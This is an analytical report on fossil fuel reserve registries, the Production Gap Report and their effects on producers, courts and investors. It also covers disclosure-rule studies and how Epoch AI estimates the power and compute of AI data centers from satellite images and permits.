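The main finding at the registry's launch was that producing and burning the world's fossil fuel reserves would release over 3.5 trillion tonnes of greenhouse gases. Carbon Tracker reported that this was more than seven times the IPCC's estimated budget from 2020 of 500 billion tonnes for an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. By September 2022 the world had used part of that budget. *Fossil fuel reserves contain 3.5 trillion tonnes of CO2* (2022), an AFP story in The Malaysian Insight, gave the UN's estimate of the remainder as 360 billion tonnes. Emissions from the reserves would be nearly ten times that amount.

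Much of the total is coal that companies may never mine. US coal reserves alone contain 520 billion tonnes, according to NDTV's copy of the AFP story. At the current rate of mining, they would last more than 500 years. When comparing reserves with future production, Global Registry of Fossil Fuels' *Emissions and fossil fuel reserves* counts only 50 years of coal production, because experts agree that much of the rest would stay in the ground even without climate policy. The same cap would reduce the US coal figure to around 50 billion tonnes. Carbon Tracker also announced that the US and Russia each had enough reserves to use up the entire budget, but for the US, at least, that seems to depend on coal that experts expect to stay in the ground.

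The registry understates oil and gas, by contrast, because it counts only proven reserves, the most certain category. In a survey of 2,900 fields, totals that included less certain deposits were 40 to 70 percent higher.

The larger limitation is that reserve figures don't include extraction dates. A company might extract a deposit next year, in 2060 or never, so a country with huge untouched reserves can look worse than one that is rapidly emptying a small field. The Production Gap Report is more useful for finding out what governments intend, despite the weaknesses in its sources.

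The registry estimates future production by dividing IEA scenarios among countries, rather than by using national plans. The Global Registry of Fossil Fuels' *Matching future production to the energy transition* describes the results as "purely a thought experiment". The IEA gives only world totals in its scenario for net zero emissions by 2050, so the registry takes each country's production from a less ambitious scenario and reduces all of it by the same proportion. The resulting national figures do not represent agreed fair shares of the cuts.

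### A campaign's idea with a neutral label

The registry began as a proposal by the campaign for a fossil fuel treaty. In the 2020 white paper, Rebecca Byrnes of the Fossil Fuel Treaty initiative described a registry that governments would own and a UN body would probably host. While diplomats worked on this official registry, civil society groups would build a prototype from public data.

Under Byrnes's proposal, governments would report past production, all reserves, and deposits that companies had a licence to explore. They would separately list "developed" reserves, which are those in fields and mines already operating or under construction. Byrnes preferred developed reserves to stated production plans because they would be harder for governments to manipulate. Each government would also report the fuel on its own territory in one table and the fuel its companies control abroad in another,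 so anyone could check one country's figures against another's.

The treaty campaign provided the registry's first funding, and Carbon Tracker and Global Energy Monitor presented a prototype at COP26 in Glasgow in November 2021. Carole Dieschbourg, Luxembourg's environment minister, said in the launch material on Carbon Tracker's *Media Resources* page that the prototype could make a major contribution, "especially if it is adopted by governments". The registry's current website lists the New York Community Trust and the Generation Foundation as supporters, and no longer lists the treaty campaign.

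Carbon Tracker calls the registry "entirely policy neutral". In the older questions and answers, this means only that the registry doesn't favour or oppose any particular policy or market mechanism for the energy transition. People can be neutral in this sense and still want a transition, as several of those involved clearly did. Byrnes, by then the treaty initiative's deputy director, helped compile the registry. At the launch, Tuvalu's minister Simon Kofe welcomed a tool that could help in "effectively ending coal, oil and gas production".

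The claim of neutrality is fairly convincing for the calculations, since anyone can download the spreadsheets and change the factors. It is less convincing for the choice of what to publicize, because a headline total that includes centuries of coal is more useful to a campaign than one with the 50-year cap. The registry is also not a fully independent check on the Production Gap Report, because Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute, a lead author of that report, sat on the registry's technical advisory panel.

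### Old data and absent governments

The Global Registry of Fossil Fuels is "constantly collecting new data", according to its front page, *Global Registry of Fossil Fuel Reserves and Emissions*. In mid-2026 it listed 46,741 assets and groups of assets. That is fewer than the 50,000 fields announced at launch, but the two numbers are hard to compare because some entries are groups. The listed assets covered 68 percent of oil projects by emissions, 87 percent of gas projects and 93 percent of coal projects.

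Most other signs suggest that little has changed since the launch. The registry calculates past emissions only up to 2020. Global Registry of Fossil Fuels' *Status of Registry Data* (2021) lists national data series from BP and the US Energy Information Administration that end in 2020, and one from the oil exporters' group OPEC that ends in 2019. The main spreadsheet on Global Registry of Fossil Fuels' *Data Sets and Downloads* page contains the data published at launch. According to *The Global Registry of Fossil Fuels* by Ecosyste.ms, a service that monitors open-source software, developers last changed the website's code in December 2022, though the data could be newer than the code because the website loads them from a separate server.

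Ending the data in 2020 is also a problem because the pandemic had cut demand for oil, and the registry scales its projections from that year's production. Giant oil fields can produce for decades, so old figures are still a reasonable guide to where they are and roughly how big they are, but a list of AI data centers that stopped after two years would leave out much of what matters.

The registry's website doesn't name any government that reports to it or has verified its entries. The only government data in the registry are those that officials published for other purposes. In its 2021 briefing, the Fossil Fuel Treaty campaign hoped governments would report into the registry and verify their own data. Carbon Tracker's *Submission in Response to the Call for Inputs* (2023), sent to the UN climate secretariat, still described this as "our plan" and added that UNEP had agreed to work with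 Carbon Tracker to promote the registry to governments.

One reason is that they don't have to take part. UN climate rules require countries to report emissions, but not fuel production or reserves. Carbon Tracker proposed adding columns to the existing UN forms, which would have made it easier to trace emissions back to production. It also pointed out that only six countries outside the group with the strictest reporting duties had ever reported emissions from oil production, although every major producer has officials who could compile the figures.

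This failure matters more to the treaty campaign than the old data does. Byrnes's white paper argued that the registry's purpose was to get governments to acknowledge and publish their own figures, because private databases already contained much of the information. A registry compiled by outsiders can inform the public, but governments can still dismiss its figures because they didn't produce them.

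### Two counts from 2026

Two other organisations have published more recent figures. Oil Change International (2026), a research and campaign group, counts only developed fields and mines, the category that Byrnes wanted governments to list separately. They would release 897 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly seven times the remaining budget of 130 billion. Developed gas fields alone would exceed the budget. That budget gives the world only a one-in-two chance of staying within 1.5°C, according to *Existing Fossil Projects Put 1.5°C Far Out of Reach* (Beer, 2026). Carbon Tracker used the same odds in 2022.

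The 2022 and 2026 headlines both contain the number seven, but by coincidence. Carbon Tracker compared a much larger amount of fuel with a much larger budget. The other recent figures come from IISD's *Carbon Minefields Oil and Gas Exploration Monitor* (2026), a monthly newsletter that estimated emissions from new exploration licences. Setting each count against both budgets makes the differences easier to see:

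| Count | What it includes | Billion tonnes | Multiple of 500 billion (2020 budget) | Multiple of 130 billion (2026 budget) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Tracker, 2022 | All reserves, all greenhouse gases | 3,500 | 7 | 27 |
| Oil Change International, 2026 | Developed fields and mines, carbon dioxide only | 897 | 1.8 | 6.9 |
| IISD, August 2026 | Exploration licences open for bids or under evaluation | 27 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
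| IISD, August 2026 | Exploration licences awarded in the past 12 months | 1.5 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

Changes in the budget can affect these multiples more than changes in the fuel. In an earlier release for COP30 in 2025, Oil Change International reported that developed fields and mines held more than 3.5 times the remaining budget. The multiple has nearly doubled since then. The world emits only about 43 billion tonnes a year, so unless the estimate of developed fuel also grew a great deal, most of the increase must come from a lower estimate of the budget.

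The Oil Change International count is the most informative of the three for estimating future production. Companies have already invested in the fields and mines it covers, so they have a strong reason to keep extracting. It still isn't a forecast, because owners can close a field early.

IISD's monitor covered an earlier stage, when a government first allows a company to look for oil or gas. Governments awarded 768 licences in the 12 months to July 2026. The 154 licences still open for bids or under evaluation had an average potential of about 176 million tonnes, compared with 2 million for those already awarded. IISD doesn't explain this difference. Estimates for unexplored areas are uncertain because a company may find nothing. Governments may also not award the pending licences.

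The monitor's figures could also change a lot after publication. A summary of the April edition on IISD's *Existing oil, gas and coal extraction sites need to be closed down* page put potential emissions from the licences awarded in March 2026 at 93.1 million tonnes. By August, the figure for that month's licences had risen to 315.6 million, more than three times as high. The data came from Rystad Energy, a commercial provider, and IISD published them with Rystad's permission, so outsiders couldn't easily find out what had changed. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote most of the text, and IISD's experts then reviewed it.

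IISD ended the monitor in August 2026, saying that many other organisations now track fossil fuel supply and that it wanted to focus on helping governments carry out a transition. That leaves fewer regular sources on the earliest stage of new production, although Global Energy Monitor still publishes an open tracker of oil and gas extraction.

### Fields and national totals

Governments license projects and companies invest in them individually, so a campaigner or investor who wants to influence a decision needs to know which project it concerns. A list of fields can also show how concentrated emissions are, while national totals don't show whether a country's oil comes from one giant field or a thousand small ones. When the registry launched, the 12 sites with the highest emissions were all in the Gulf or Russia, according to the AFP story in Dawn.

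Project data also make it possible to add up a company's activities across countries. Scientific American's *U.S. Fossil-Fuel Reserves Alone Could Put Global Climate Targets Out of Reach* reported that ExxonMobil's projects in development in 14 countries could release as much as 3 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, and Shell's new projects in 21 countries 2.5 billion. National accounts include those emissions in the totals of the countries where the companies operate, so they don't show each company's share.

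But the registry can't reliably show which fields emit the most per barrel. The registry's paper *Carbon Intensity in the Fossil Fuel Supply Chain* acknowledges that supply-chain emissions vary considerably between fields and that public data for individual fields are extremely rare. The registry therefore gives the fields in a country the same supply-chain factor. A field where the operator burns off large amounts of unwanted gas would look no worse per barrel than a well-run field in the same country. The ranking of fields within a country mostly reflects how much they produce.

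National totals are more complete than the registry's data on individual assets, especially for oil, where those assets cover only about two-thirds of emissions. The totals also show whether closing a field has reduced a country's production or other fields have replaced the lost output. And they can be compared with public finances, which matter when a government decides how fast it can afford to stop production. Carbon Tracker found that in 2018 Iraq collected nearly $100 in tax for each tonne of emissions from its fossil fuel production, while the United Kingdom collected just over $5.

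## Has publishing these numbers changed what producers do?

There is no good evidence that any producer has extracted less fuel because of the Production Gap Report or the registry. Lawyers, judges and officials have used the report in public documents, but there is much less evidence that investors have acted on the report or the registry. Some disclosure rules have changed what companies do, such as the one that makes US power plants publish their emissions. Researchers could measure that change because they could compare the companies with similar ones that the rules didn't cover.

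### Courts, ministries and negotiations

The UK came close to making the production gap part of its licensing decisions. After a review in March 2021, the government proposed a "climate compatibility checkpoint", a set of tests for ministers to consider before each new round of oil and gas exploration licences. The consultation document, *Designing a Climate Compatibility Checkpoint for Future Oil and Gas Licensing*, listed six possible tests, the last being the global production gap.

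The Climate Change Committee, the government's official adviser on climate policy, supported a checkpoint. Its *Letter to Kwasi Kwarteng Climate Compatibility of New Oil and Gas Fields* (2022), addressed to the then energy secretary, cited the Production Gap Report as evidence that a purely demand-side policy was risky. The committee wrote that without limits on supply, companies could extract far more than climate commitments allow, and that either the world would miss its goals or the companies would be left with wells and mines they couldn't use.

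Some respondents to the consultation, particularly campaign groups, told the government that the production gap would be the most important test. Under the simplest version of this test, the UK would fail as long as any gap existed, which would have ruled out new licences for the foreseeable future. Other respondents wanted UK production to fall faster than the world average, either because poorer countries had a stronger claim to keep producing or because the most expensive oil basins should close first. The data sources they suggested included the Production Gap Report and the Global Registry of Fossil Fuels.

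In September 2022, the UK government rejected the test. It accepted that the gap existed and mattered, and that producers would have to leave some oil and gas in the ground. But it argued that if the UK produced less, countries such as the United States and Canada would produce more, so global emissions might not fall. It called the cooperation needed to share out cuts fairly "completely improbable". It also mentioned problems with data quality and didn't want to imply that it supported unilateral cuts. Officials could still show ministers, as background, how fast UK production was expected to decline.

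Better data would have answered only one of these objections. The gap is a global total, so a minister can't use it to work out how much the UK should cut. Someone first has to divide the limit among countries, and governments have never agreed how to do that.

The final checkpoint's three tests covered the industry's progress in reducing emissions from its own operations, how those emissions compared with other countries', and whether the UK was a net importer of oil and gas. None of the tests had a pass mark or counted the emissions from burning the fuel. An article in The Conversation described the checkpoint as not fit for purpose. Ministers first used it for the 33rd licensing round in 2023. All 27 licences in the first batch and all 24 in the second went ahead as compatible with the UK's climate targets, according to *Paving the way to net zero* (2024) from the University of Oxford's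 Smith School.

The question of whether other producers replace lost output came up again in *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in June 2024. The council had approved 20 years of oil production at a well site without assessing the emissions from burning the oil. The judges ruled by three to two that those emissions were effects of the project, so the environmental assessment should have included them.

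Lord Leggatt cited the Production Gap Report in the first two paragraphs of the majority judgment, which he wrote. He cited the 2023 edition for the fact that close to 90 percent of carbon dioxide emissions come from burning fossil fuels. From the 2019 edition, he took an estimate that for each barrel of oil left undeveloped in one region, the world eventually consumes 0.2 to 0.6 fewer barrels. By that estimate, other producers replace 40 to 80 of every 100 barrels a country leaves in the ground. Two years before the judgment, the UK government had written that it had seen no clear evidence that cutting UK production would reduce global consumption at all.

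Net Zero Watch's *The Supreme Court's curious source*, by the renewable energy developer Bruno Prior, criticizes the court for relying on this estimate. Prior writes that it comes from a single study, whose lead author, Peter Erickson, also co-wrote the 2019 report, and that some economics professors consider the question less clear-cut. That is a fair criticism of how the court handled a contested number, but Prior seems to exaggerate when he calls the reports a key source for the decision. Both sides agreed that someone would inevitably burn the oil, and nobody disputed that this would significantly affect the climate. They disagreed about whether the law treated those emissions as effects of the well, and the majority could have reached the same answer without citing the Production Gap Report.

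Under the *Finch* ruling, a council may still approve a harmful project, such as a new well, as long as it has published and considered the environmental harm. The ruling therefore created a kind of disclosure rule for individual sites. It gives the public information that is much more closely tied to a decision than the global figures are, because each disclosure concerns one well that a council must approve or refuse.

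The African Union (2024) also quoted the 2023 edition of the report in a December 2024 submission to the International Court of Justice, to argue that developed countries should phase out fossil fuels first. The quoted passage concerns countries' differing abilities to make the transition, not the size of the gap. The Court's 2025 advisory opinion held that licensing fossil fuel exploration may breach international law, but Jones (2025), in *What does the International Court of Justice ruling mean*, traces that finding to treaties and customary law, not to the report.

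The report's link to the COP28 agreement to "transition away from fossil fuels" is much weaker. The 2023 edition came out a few weeks before the conference, so delegates could have read it. In its press release for the 2025 edition, the Stockholm Environment Institute cites the COP28 wording and urges governments to honour it, but doesn't claim that the report helped bring it about. Governments were already moving in that direction, as the Glasgow Climate Pact of 2021 had called for phasing down coal power that lacks carbon capture. Showing that the report influenced the wording would take evidence such as a draft text that cited the report, or an account by a negotiator who had used it to persuade someone.

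### Investors

The Global Registry of Fossil Fuels, launched in 2022, was intended partly to help investors spot "stranded" assets, meaning fields and mines that could become worthless as the world burns less fuel. Fox Business' *New fossil fuel registry makes it easier for investors* quoted Eric Christian Pedersen, head of responsible investments at Nordea Asset Management, who called the data "an enormous help". He expected to use the data to decide which companies to pressure and which were most at risk.

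But Pedersen said this at the launch, so it shows only what an investor planned to do. Evidence of an effect would be a fund selling its shares in a company because of the registry, or the share prices of companies with high-emission fields falling compared with those of their competitors.

A large reaction would have been surprising, because the registry mostly collects figures that governments and companies had already published. Big investors can also buy newer data from commercial providers, so free access matters more to campaigners and small funds. The market lacked information about how individual fields operate. Deborah Gordon, of the Rocky Mountain Institute's climate intelligence group, told Fox Business that data on reservoirs and activity were "difficult, if not impossible" to find. The registry doesn't fill this gap, since it uses one supply-chain factor for all the fields in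 a country.

Investors also have little influence over much of the industry, because state companies dominate production in China and Saudi Arabia.

### Extraction since 2023

According to the Production Gap Report, 11 of the 20 countries it profiles raised their near-term plans for at least one fuel between 2023 and 2025. All 20 still give substantial financial and policy support to fossil fuel production. Over the same two years, the number of countries developing scenarios for domestic production in line with net zero rose from four to six. Inside Climate News identified the two additions as Brazil and Colombia.

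The press release for the 2025 edition overstates this improvement by saying that six countries are "developing domestic fossil fuel production aligned with" net zero targets. The report's summary mentions only scenarios. A scenario is a calculation of how much a country could produce while meeting its targets, and a ministry can publish one and still issue drilling licences.

Nobody knows what governments would have planned if the report didn't exist, so neither the 11 countries nor the two new scenarios show whether it is working. Perhaps 14 countries would have raised their plans instead of 11. Every government could read the report at the same time, so there is no comparison group of similar countries that never saw it.

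Both changes could have other explanations. The biggest increases in planned production came from a slower decline in Chinese coal mining and faster growth in US gas, and energy policy in both countries depends on many things besides a report by three research institutes. The new scenarios may reflect COP28's call for countries to submit climate targets in line with 1.5°C, since a government preparing such a target would have had a reason to model its future production anyway.

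The US government's response in 2025 shows one limit to what publicity can achieve. The report called the United States "the starkest case of a country recommitting to fossil fuels", even though its figures left out most of the fossil fuel support that the Trump administration and Congress had introduced that year. Asked for a response, White House spokesperson Taylor Rogers told Inside Climate News that the president had ended "Joe Biden's war on American energy" and would continue to restore the country's energy dominance.

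Rogers replied without disputing the numbers. A gap between plans and climate limits can embarrass a government that accepts the limits, but the White House regarded higher production as an achievement. A government with that view could welcome a larger figure in the next edition.

Fossil fuel emissions may fall slightly in 2026, but this isn't evidence that publishing the numbers has changed what producers do either. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4 percent to 38.2 billion tonnes, with oil emissions down 1.9 percent, gas down 0.3 percent and coal up 0.6 percent. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes the decline largely to the drop in oil after the Iran conflict and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The projection ranges from a fall of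 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent, so emissions may not fall at all. When deforestation and other land-use change are included, carbon dioxide emissions are projected to rise from 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025 to a record 43.3 billion in 2026.

Besides the war, another cause is growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles, which now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. This growth reduces demand for fuel, while the war interrupted supply, probably for a short time, but neither is a decision by a producer to extract less. Pierre Friedlingstein, who led the Global Carbon Budget study, warned that a reduction driven partly by geopolitical shocks isn't a sustainable climate solution.

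A supply shock can also push governments towards more production. In the UK consultation, some respondents cited rising energy prices and recent geopolitical events to argue for more domestic oil and gas. If governments accept that argument in response to the Iran conflict, planned production for 2030 could rise in the next edition even if fossil fuel emissions do fall in 2026.

### Disclosure rules with a comparison group

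Researchers can measure the effect of disclosure when a rule applies to some companies but not to similar ones. They compare how emissions changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose emissions fall by 10 percent at companies that must report and by 3 percent at those that don't have to. The 3 percent probably reflects things that affected both groups, such as fuel prices, so the rule would account for the other 7 percentage points.

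Since 2010, US facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year have had to report their greenhouse gas emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes the figures for each site. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) compared power plants covered by the programme with plants outside it. The covered plants reduced their emission rates by 7 percent relative to the others, and the reduction was larger at plants owned by publicly traded companies.

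Part of that reduction came from some companies shifting emissions from their plants that had to report to their plants that didn't. This lowered the published figures without helping the climate. It also exaggerated the measured effect, because it raised emissions in the comparison group.

Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, studied the same programme across thousands of facilities in many industries and found that they cut emissions by 7.9 percent after the data became public. Tomar thinks the most likely reason is benchmarking. Managers could see for the first time how their plant compared with similar ones, and those whose plants compared badly had reason to worry about future legislation.

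In 2013, the UK began requiring listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger, Reichelstein and colleagues, 2021) compared affected companies with similar companies elsewhere in Europe, using emissions records from the EU's carbon market, which covered both groups. The UK companies reduced their emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins.

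Those carbon market records were already public, plant by plant. The new rule put each company's total in a document that its shareholders receive every year, and this apparently made a difference. But the UK also began taxing the carbon in power stations' fuel in 2013, so any estimate for that period has to separate the effects of the two policies.

The Toxics Release Inventory is older and better known, but the evidence for its effect is less clear. A 1986 law requires US factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their toxic emissions more than others in the same industries.

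That comparison is weaker than the ones for greenhouse gases. Investors' reactions, rather than a legal threshold, determined which group each company fell into, and the companies investors punished may have differed in other ways, for example by having more cheap ways to clean up. There are also no comparable figures from before the inventory began, so nobody can check whether emissions were already falling.

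Some of the large fall in total reported releases during the inventory's first decade, which supporters often cite, may not reflect real reductions. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that up to 40 percent of the decline in Massachusetts could have come from plants that dropped below the reporting threshold and stopped reporting. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' figures with readings from government air monitors and found that, for some chemicals, the readings didn't show the reported improvement.

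The greenhouse gas studies found surprisingly similar reductions, of 7 to 8 percent, in two countries and many industries. I would not expect disclosure alone to achieve much more, and the true reduction may be somewhat smaller because of the shifting between power plants.

### How the fossil fuel tools compare

In all these cases, the published figure belonged to someone who could change it. The US rules name individual sites. The UK rule names only companies, but each company is still responsible for its total, so naming sites isn't strictly necessary. The figures were also comparable because everyone reported the same way every year. The audience included people the companies had reason to fear, such as shareholders, neighbours or legislators.

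| Disclosure | Who is named | Comparable figures | New figures | Audience with some power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US greenhouse gas reporting | Facilities | Yes | Every year | Investors, legislators |
| UK company reporting | Companies | Yes | Every year | Shareholders |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Factories | Mostly, but self-reported | Every year | Residents, investors, press |
| Production Gap Report | Countries, but the gap is global | Partly, since some are targets and others forecasts | About every two years | Other governments, courts, press |
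| Global Registry of Fossil Fuels | Fields, mines and countries | For production, but not for supply-chain emissions per barrel | Emissions only up to 2020 | Investors, campaigners |

The Production Gap Report is weakest at holding individual producers responsible. Its headline figure combines all producers' plans, so any one of them can agree that the gap is a serious problem and continue to expand, as the UK did. The country profiles partly make up for this by showing each government's production plans alongside its own climate promises.

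The Global Registry of Fossil Fuels does better at naming producers, and it converts data from many sources into a common form so that users can compare them. But benchmarking needs figures that change when a company improves, and the registry's old data and national averages can't reflect those improvements. Field operators also never had to measure or sign anything, whereas the law required companies in the disclosure studies to report their own figures.

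Power plants and factories emit carbon dioxide and toxic chemicals as by-products, and many can cut these emissions a little without selling less. The UK companies' stable margins suggest that the first cuts were cheap. Even if both fossil fuel tools were perfect, acting on them would mean selling less of a producer's main product, which for some governments is also a main source of revenue. The disclosure studies are therefore better evidence that publicity could reduce leaks and waste at oil fields than that it could close the fields.

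Even the full effect from those studies would leave most of the gap. If the 1.5°C limit for 2030 is 100 units, governments plan to produce about 220. An 8 percent reduction would bring that down to about 202, still roughly twice the limit.

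## Which planned AI data centers can outsiders see, and how accurately?

Private companies plan most of the world's AI data centers, and few governments publish projections that researchers could add up as the Production Gap Report does. Epoch AI's database of AI data centers is the closest counterpart to the fossil fuel tools. Like the Global Registry of Fossil Fuels, it lists individual sites, gives their size in a common unit and is free to download.

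Epoch AI's database is much more current than the registry. It covered 13 American sites at launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By the end of November 2026, it listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the electricity capacity of the computing equipment alone. Cooling and other overhead bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts.

The ranking can change within weeks. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 in Memphis second, with 946 megawatts. By the end of the month it was first, with 1,246 megawatts, and it also led by compute, with almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

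### Finding a site

Epoch AI's researchers learn of most sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, according to its *Methodology*. The New York Times, for example, alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. They searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it because they looked like Amazon's in Indiana. They found other Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta data center in Ohio.

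From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory, so the researchers look for a combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. AI chips give off so much heat that most operators put the cooling equipment outside the building, where it appears as rectangular boxes with fans on top. The generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the walls. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 show cleared land and new roofs, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better.

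Permits can show what a company intends to build before it appears in images. US data centers normally need an air quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute the air. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and often includes blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the name of the owner. Many operators install enough backup power to run the whole site, so total generator capacity is a rough measure of the site's size. This measure is less accurate for the largest new sites, which increasingly have much less backup than they would need at full power.

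Permit rules vary between local governments, and even more between countries. Where officials don't post permit documents online, the researchers know much less about a site's future, especially before construction starts.

### From cooling fans to chips

Sometimes a company discloses how many chips a site holds, and Epoch AI can work out the power from that. More often, Epoch AI has to estimate the power from the cooling equipment, and then the number of chips from the power. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much computing a building can do.

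Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts how much heat a unit can remove from the type of cooling, the unit's floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of a site's total power capacity to its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

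One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit gives the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute make one "ton" of cooling, which removes 4,396 watts of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

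The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, but their agreement confirms only the cooling capacity. With an overhead of between 1 and 1.2, the formula would put the building's IT power at 175 to 210 megawatts. A site-by-site table from Epoch AI lists only 158 megawatts for the entire Omaha data center in October 2025. Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference. Google may have installed spare cooling towers, and counting those would overstate the computing inside.

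To get from power to chips, Epoch AI needs to know which chips a site uses. If nobody has disclosed this, it assumes that the owner installed what it had bought about three months earlier, according to Epoch AI's separate estimates of chip sales. The number of chips is then:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 covers the rest of each server and the other computing equipment. (For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI calculates the server's share from data sheets.) At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, each building has 103 megawatts of IT power and uses Nvidia chips that draw about 1,200 watts each:

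103,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 49,000 chips

Crusoe, the company that built the site, disclosed 50,000 per building, so the formula works well here. The last step converts the chips into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the speed of one H100 with 8-bit numbers, which is roughly double its speed with more precise 16-bit numbers. Each chip in Abilene does about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 50,000 of them equal about 126,000 H100s. Epoch AI's entry for the site, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, gives 127,000 for the first building.

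Epoch AI also estimates each site's cost by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt. Because the rate is the same for every site, the cost estimates add no information beyond the IT power estimates.

### Errors and corrections

Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 1,000 megawatts for a site, there is a four-in-five chance that the true figure is between about 710 and 1,400.

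In theory, the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two, because operators can run the same unit in different ways. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. The model is probably less accurate than this comparison suggests, because the researchers had partly tuned it to those same figures.

Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for one building, which they recognized as unrealistic for its size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

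Epoch AI's researchers often find mistakes only because somebody at a company shares information. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records two such corrections from April 2026. The researchers had estimated that Abilene was running at 0.6 gigawatts of facility power, but halved that estimate after a post by Oracle, which owns the chips, implied that only two buildings were operating. They also lowered their estimate of the final compute at Meta's Prometheus site from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents because an industry expert told them that some of the buildings weren't what they had assumed.

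Even capacity listed as operating is partly a projection. Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings in Abilene, and gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI counts those two as operating since 1 November, because in March one of them looked much as an earlier building had seven months before it opened. This estimate may well be right, but the two buildings account for a quarter of the site's 824 megawatts.

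### What images can't show

Researchers disagree about how much satellite images can reveal. In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from an image of a data center's roof how many chips are inside, what type they are, or how much power they use.

In reply to this objection, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that ordinary satellite images can't show chips, but argues that they can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. The report's author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so this isn't an independent assessment of Epoch AI's methods.

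The reply seems right about power in megawatts, which is all that the factor of 1.4 covers, but the objection seems much stronger for compute in H100-equivalents. In the data republished by Globaia (2026), Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, China, has 169 megawatts of IT power and an estimated 213,000 Nvidia H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules. Those chips are equivalent to about 32,000 H100s, or 190 per megawatt, compared with about 1,240 per megawatt at Abilene. Anyone who assumed that Zhangbei used the same chips as Abilene would overestimate its compute by a factor of 6.5.

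Chip type matters most in China, where Epoch AI has the least visibility. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in the database in September 2026 were Chinese, because so little there can be verified from open sources. Epoch AI has since studied Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the Horinger site has 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2.

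Images of a data center don't show who uses it. AI companies rent much of their compute from cloud companies, often under secret contracts, so Epoch AI labels some users as "likely" or "speculative".

According to the Federation of American Scientists, satellite imagery also has practical limits. Clouds and smoke can hide a site, a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, and unknown data centers are hard to find from images alone. Thermal images might show whether a finished building is running, but they would not identify the chips inside. A satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

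### Operating and planned capacity

Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026 (90 percent interval: 30 to 79 percent), up from about 15 percent at launch. The database could therefore be missing anywhere from about a fifth to more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

Most of the sites are in the United States. Epoch AI generally includes US sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have at least 100 megawatts of IT power when complete. The power threshold is lower for other countries. Smaller sites are harder to find, and together they may hold a lot of compute.

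A planned site enters the database only after construction has started, and only if Epoch AI thinks it has a significant chance of completion. The totals below come from Globaia, which compiled Epoch AI's projections for 86 sites in early September 2026:

| Date | IT power (GW) | Compute (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026, operating | 13.3 | 13.9 |
| January 2027 | 19.1 | 24.6 |
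| January 2028 | 31.4 | 51.9 |
| January 2029 | 35.6 | 64.0 |
| January 2030 | 35.7 | 64.0 |

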